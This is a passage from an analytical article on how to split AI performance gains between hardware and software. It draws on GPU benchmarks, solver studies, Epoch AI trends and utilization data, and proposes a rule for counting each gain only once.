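Nvidia's comparison of the A100 and H100, which shows gains of 6.7x overall and 2.5x from software on the A100 alone, covers three of the four combinations of hardware and software. Nvidia published no result for an H100 running the A100's software from July 2020. The 48% share for software calculated from those figures therefore counts the software gain first, on the A100, and the hardware gain second. If newer software helped the H100 more than the A100, the Shapley share, which averages over both orders, would be higher.

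### Combinations that cannot run

A kernel written for one generation of chips may not run on older or newer ones. FlashAttention-3, for example, requires circuits that the A100 lacks, and it does not run on Blackwell either.

One way to fill the gap is to define software by date instead of by program, and use the best version available for each chip. In 2023, FlashAttention-2 reached 230 TFLOPS on the A100 and 364 on the H100. A year later, FlashAttention-3 reached 760 on the H100. If the A100's best speed stayed at 230, the software gain was 1.0x on the A100 and 2.1x on the H100. The Shapley split is then 1.4x for software and 2.3x for hardware. However, this method can understate how much software could improve an old chip if developers stop tuning code for it.

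In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested all four combinations of old and new software and hardware on ordinary processors. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019, all programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true, on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved, calculated from their results for each solver.

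| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 53 | 94 |
| Computer from 2019 | 80 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved more problems than old solvers on the new one, so software contributed at least as much as hardware by this measure. The Shapley split is 2.1x for software and 1.8x for hardware. These are ratios of problems solved, not of speed, and the new solvers on the new computer solved almost all of the 200 problems.

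Even this test required compromises. Fichte and colleagues had to edit old source code before modern compilers would accept it, and they could not get one well-known old solver to run on a modern system. They also excluded recent problem sets that were too large for the old computer.

### Mathematical solvers from 2001 to 2020

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study, but it had to omit one of the four combinations. It examined software for optimization problems such as scheduling. In a linear program (LP), all quantities can take fractional values. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder.

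For each problem, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest time among the leading solvers of about 2001 with the fastest among those of about 2020. They ran both groups on the same modern eight-core PC with default settings. Both groups solved 56 of 60 LPs and 105 of 339 MILPs within 24 hours. On these problems, the new solvers were on average about 9 times as fast for LPs and 50 times as fast for MILPs.

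To measure the hardware gain, they ran an old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern PC. Across 33 linear programs, the PC was 21 times as fast on average, with a range of 16 to 47. With another solution method, it was about 20 times as fast, but only about 10 times as fast when other work kept it fully busy.

| | Hardware gain | Software gain | Total | Software's share (logarithmic) |
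|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | About 20x | About 9x | About 180x | 42% |
| MILP | About 20x | About 50x | About 1,000x | 57% |

These totals come from measuring the hardware gain first and the software gain second. Koch and colleagues could not measure them in the reverse order because they found no current solvers that run on the old 32-bit computers. The MILP total also relies on the assumption that the hardware gain measured on LPs applies to MILPs.

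The averages leave out the problems that only the new solvers could handle. In one collection of 240 MILP problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within 24 hours on the modern PC, while the new solvers took an average of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues declined to combine these with the other problems because the result would depend on arbitrary rules for counting failures. Counting each failure as taking the full time limit gives a speedup of 37x with a one-hour limit and 335x with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit gives 8,125x. GPU comparisons have the same difficulty when the old software could not fit a model in memory or reach the required speed per user.

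Hardware and software gains can also overlap instead of reinforcing each other. Better MILP algorithms leave fewer branches to search, which makes extra processor cores less useful, since they mainly help to search many branches at once. In a four-way table, this overlap would make the combined gain smaller than the product of the separate gains.

### Substitutes for the full test

Where the full test is impossible, the simplest substitute is to compare successive software versions on one machine. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes such a series for two commercial MILP solvers, whose speed on fixed hardware and 1,892 problems doubled every 13 months for 21 years, or about 90% a year. The 50x speedup reported by Koch and colleagues works out to 22% a year. The periods and problems differed, so even a series with fixed hardware does not give a universal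 rate of software progress.

For GPUs, the repeated MLPerf results on the A100 and H100 are the closest equivalent. Each GPU's results fill one row of the four-way table. Multiplying the A100's software gain up to a certain date by the H100's lead on that date and the H100's software gain afterward links the rows. The product is a valid total for one order of events, but it does not show how the later software would have affected the A100's performance.

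Software does not affect trends in specified peak throughput. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of AI chips has grown 36% a year. It counts Tensor Cores and smaller number formats as additional improvements, so this trend understates growth in the peak throughput that neural networks use. From the A100 to the H100 SXM, Epoch's figures for 16-bit arithmetic rise 1.7x without Tensor Cores and 3.2x with them. An analyst who took 1.7x as the hardware gain would credit software with a gain of almost 1.9x that came from the chip.

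Epoch AI also estimates that peak performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Epoch calculates performance by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 has the same score in BF16 and FP8, because FP8 doubles the operations per second and halves the bits. The measure therefore excludes users' gains from switching formats, and it also excludes gains in utilization. Epoch notes that real performance depends heavily on software, memory bandwidth and networking.

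Trend estimates that leave out software can miss large gains over short periods. In Epoch's data, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, before Blackwell chips arrived. During 2024, new software alone made existing H100s 34–57% faster at training.

A newer comparison, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, combines chip sales with measured performance. It found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6x. More memory bandwidth and better connections between chips could explain part of the remaining factor of 1.8x. That factor is an upper bound on software's contribution only if the other changes did not reduce performance.

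Regression is another substitute. An analyst can fit a model such as

log(speed) = effect of the chip + *g* × software date

where *g* is the annual software gain in logarithms. With only the results 100 (old, old) and 600 (new, new) from the invented example, any two gains that multiply to 6x fit equally well. Adding the 180 for new software on the old chip gives 1.8x for software and 3.3x for hardware, but only by assuming that software helps both chips equally. Regression needs results in which old chips run new software, and companies often stop publishing them once a new chip arrives.

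A model that leaves out the date can overestimate the effect of software. In *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024) modeled results from SPEC, a long-running benchmark for ordinary processors, using the number of cores and a compiler option that spreads work over several cores. The option's coefficient was 2.20 in natural logarithms, equal to a ninefold speedup. It probably includes many other improvements in newer machines, because the model had no term for the date and nearly all results in the 2017 version of the benchmark used the option.

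Wang and colleagues also found that one program in the 2006 version, libquantum, disproportionately affected the overall score. It contained a loop that compilers could optimize, and the next version dropped the program. A task with an unusually large software gain, such as BERT, can affect an average over a few GPU tasks just as much.

The last substitute measures software against a limit calculated from the hardware. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. It scores each kernel's time on a scale between the time of a standard PyTorch version and a theoretical minimum for the chip. Unlike the minimum, the PyTorch time changes with each release of Huawei's software, so the benchmark records which release produced it. The paper also describes SOL-ExecBench, a similar benchmark for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

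Such a limit still depends on the algorithm and number format it assumes. In the earlier example of attention over 8,192 tokens, the ordinary method takes at least 267 microseconds on an A100. FlashAttention-2, running at 73% of peak throughput, would take about 150 microseconds.

### Why utilization stays flat while software improves

Tracking utilization separately from peak throughput should reveal what software adds, but few developers publish it. Epoch AI breaks down the growth in compute for the largest training runs since 2018 as follows:

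| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x |
| Training time | 1.53x |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17x |
| Utilization (22 models only) | 1.1x |

Epoch left utilization out of its main breakdown because the sample was small and the trend was slight, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0x to 1.2x a year. Growth of 1.1x a year would account for about 7% of compute growth on a logarithmic scale. For models with data on all three main factors, the product of those factors grew 4.27x a year, slightly more than compute itself. These data therefore do not clearly show that rising utilization contributed much.

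Published figures for individual training runs also show little change. A commenter on a blog post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes collected these:

| Training run or system | Year | Hardware | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | About 6,000 Google TPU v4 chips | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | About 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | About 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
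| Llama 4 | 2025 | About 32,000 H100s | 39% of the BF16 peak |

The highest figure is only 1.8 times the lowest. Yet many software updates have made individual chips much faster, including those that raised the H100's MFU from 34% to 54% in one year.

Both facts can be true because new hardware keeps lowering utilization. Faster chips lose a larger share of their time to delays, and larger clusters communicate more. Software then recovers the lost utilization, until a new chip or larger cluster lowers it again.

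Attention kernels' utilization fell by about half when FlashAttention-2 moved from the A100 to the H100, and FlashAttention-3 restored it. Comparing the best kernel on each chip shows almost no change in utilization, even though new software doubled the H100's speed on attention.

The share of a performance gain attributed to software depends on the accounting method. Suppose a new chip has 3.2 times the peak throughput of the old one, but utilization falls from 50% to 30% when it runs the old code. The measured hardware gain is 1.9x. New software then brings utilization back to 50%, a further gain of 1.67x, for a total of 3.2x. An estimate based on peak throughput would attribute the whole 3.2x to hardware and nothing to software, although the buyer would have received only 1.9x without the update.

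Utilization also doesn't capture gains from smaller number formats. Llama 4's 39% would be about 20% if measured against the H100's FP8 peak, even though the training speed would be the same.

### Byrnes's 20x figure

The commenter listed these training runs to challenge Byrnes's estimate, in the first version of his post, that system optimizations such as quantization, FlashAttention and better ways to divide work among GPUs had given a gain of up to 20x. The commenter replied that the gain was about 2x, because utilization had barely changed in six years. They added that a 3x faster attention kernel speeds up only part of a training run, and that many optimizations apply only to inference.

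In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised on February 9, 2026, Byrnes separates changes in utilization over time from software gains on fixed hardware. Utilization may stay about the same despite a great deal of optimization if a company's chips and models change from year to year. With the hardware and training setup fixed, software might still improve performance by 20x over a crude first version, or by perhaps 3x over a version from many months later that already has the easiest improvements.

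He also argues that such gains cannot continue exponentially on fixed hardware, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot have fewer than one bit. New chips and models create more optimization work, but each new setup also has a limit.

The revision resolves most of the disagreement. The commenter's figures show the net change, which includes the drop in utilization caused by new hardware. A same-hardware gain excludes that drop, so the figures do not rule out a large gain on one chip. But a 20x gain from utilization alone would require very low utilization at the start, such as 3% rising to 60%.

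Measured results fit the distinction between crude and mature software. JAX training on the GB300 sped up almost tenfold from a very low baseline, while H100 training of standard large models gained far less in 2024 and little afterward. Byrnes's figure of 3x for later improvements is therefore high for standard large-model training, and closer to the H100's first gain on GPT-J inference, which also started from a weak baseline.

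### How double counting arises

An estimate of AI progress can count the same utilization gain twice, once as compute and once as better algorithms. Byrnes describes a company whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, then returns to 60% when it improves its software. The next table adds numbers to his example by assuming that the company goes from 10,000 to 20,000 chips.

| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Output, in fully used chips |
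|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Larger cluster, old software | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| Larger cluster, new software | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

Output doubles, which matches the 2x increase in compute that an analyst records by counting peak throughput. Adding a 1.5x algorithmic gain for the software would give 3x, which is too high. The 1.5x gain is real, but it belongs in the calculation only if the analyst also includes the earlier drop in utilization from 60% to 40%: 2 × (40 ÷ 60) × 1.5 = 2.

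In Byrnes's other example, a company buys a chip that supports a smaller number format, and its engineers find a way to train in that format without losing accuracy. The chip's higher peak speed already appears as more compute, so the engineers' work should not count again as an algorithmic gain.

In H100 training in December 2024, switching from BF16 to FP8 doubled peak throughput but made training only 1.46 times as fast. Counting the doubled peak as more compute and the 1.46x speedup as an algorithmic gain would give a 2.9x improvement, twice the real one.

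Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting explains part of an estimate by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that progress was making AI training about 4x as efficient each year. Amodei's estimate included ways to run a model more efficiently on existing hardware. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the move to the transformer, better learning algorithms have raised efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, so he doubts they could explain a 4x gain each year.

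However, Amodei's figure doesn't necessarily involve double counting. He described improvements that let a company get the same result for less money, and better kernels do that. The gain from better kernels is counted twice if someone multiplies his rate by growth in compute that already includes it. Amodei did not break his estimate down, so its overlap with compute growth is unknown.

Even small overlaps add up. An estimate that counts an extra 1.2x each year will be 2.5x too high after five years.

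Byrnes also gives an example that counts each gain once. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat, a recent small model with similar benchmark results, cost $73. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600x reduction could combine 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizations and 8x from better data. These factors are guesses, but their product matches the measured total. Because the hardware factor comes from a trend in peak operations per dollar, the 2.5x from optimizations can include a net rise in utilization, for example from 20% to 50%, without counting it twice.

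### How published estimates treat software

Epoch's compute breakdown does not by itself double count software gains. A count of the operations in a training run already reflects utilization, since busier chips perform more operations in the same time. Omitting utilization from the breakdown therefore affects only how Epoch explains compute growth. A reader who multiplied Epoch's compute trend by an algorithmic rate that included faster kernels would count the gains from those kernels twice.

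Estimates based on prices also have to separate algorithmic progress from hardware trends. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running AI models on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the open-weight models that offered the best results for their price, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, fell 4.6x a year. They divided this rate by a hardware trend and attributed the remaining 3.2x a year to algorithmic progress.

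The remainder does not separate out utilization or precision, so it can include gains from better serving engines and smaller number formats as well as from improved models. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' definition of algorithmic progress as all technical progress other than hardware. But they also describe the result as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, and faster kernels or fuller batches do not reduce those operations.

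Serving software could account for a substantial share of the decline. On Llama 2 70B, the H100's inference performance rose up to 1.5x in the year to April 2025. If providers achieved similar gains and passed them on to customers, other causes would account for about 2.1x of the 3.2x decline. Byrnes attributes most of the decline to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

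The hardware adjustment is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43 because they assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year. The title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite describes a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, and dividing by 1.3 instead would leave 3.5x. Epoch's newer trend of 49% a year would leave 3.1x. These differences are small compared with the 90% confidence interval for the 3.2x estimate, which runs from 1.5x to 6.8x. The cited analysis uses the launch price of an eight-GPU server, so it does not measure what inference providers achieved with their software.

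The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year, which is smaller than the hardware adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with a study that found a 3.1x gain in energy efficiency on fixed hardware from 2023 to 2025. If that period was two years, the gain was about 1.8x a year, well below their main estimate.

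Later work that uses these estimates can carry over the same mixture of causes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 3.22x estimate half the weight in its measure of efficiency progress and divides the rest among three others. It treats the similarity between inference-based and training-based rates as agreement. That similarity could be a coincidence, because the price-based rate can include gains from serving software that has no effect on the operations needed for training.

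Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid most of this problem by measuring algorithmic progress in training operations. They combine results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and relate it to a model's training operations, *F*:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures the benefit of more compute, and a rise in *b* means a model achieves more with the same number of operations. Compute and algorithms usually improve together, so Ho and colleagues estimate *k* from models of different sizes that share the same training method. They find that *k* averages 0.168 and *b* rises by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

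A faster kernel does not change *F*, and neither does a switch to FP8 if the model still performs the same operations, so neither counts as algorithmic progress. Both let a company perform more operations in the same time, so they count as growth in compute. Multiplying Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress by the growth in actual training operations therefore counts system improvements only once.

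Errors can still enter through the compute data. If an analyst estimates *F* from chip-hours and assumes 40% utilization when it was really 55%, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.4. The model then seems to have needed fewer operations than it did, and part of the utilization gain appears as algorithmic progress. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in *k*, where Ho and colleagues found a range of 1x to 50x a year across three families of Llama models.

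Their equation also assumes that algorithmic gains do not depend on scale. Byrnes, drawing on other work by Gundlach and colleagues, argues that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with model size. If so, training larger transformers would look like further algorithmic progress. The four-way test has the same order problem, with hardware in place of compute.

### A rule for booking each gain once

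The rule is to choose one definition of compute at the start and assign each gain to a single category under it. The table applies this rule to three common methods.

| Gain | Compute from peak throughput | Compute from operations counted | Price of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster or cheaper chips | Peak throughput | Already in compute | Hardware price trend |
| Utilization gain | Separate utilization term | Already in compute | Remainder |
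| Precision gain | Peak, if it is for the format in use; otherwise a separate term | Already in compute | Remainder, unless the hardware trend includes the new format |
| Work-saving gain | Operations per result | Operations per result | Remainder |
| Better learning method | Operations per result | Operations per result | Remainder |

The price method cannot separate the gains in its remainder without more data, so a separate software gain should not be multiplied by it.

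MFU rises when software stops doing unnecessary work. If utilization is measured as MFU, the utilization term therefore already includes that gain, and also reducing the operations per result would count it twice. The same applies when the count of operations leaves out unnecessary work, because the compute term then already includes the gain.

The final check is to multiply the entries for hardware and software. In the invented example, performance rose from 100 to 600, so the product must be 6x. If it is higher, at least one gain has been counted twice or a loss has been left out.
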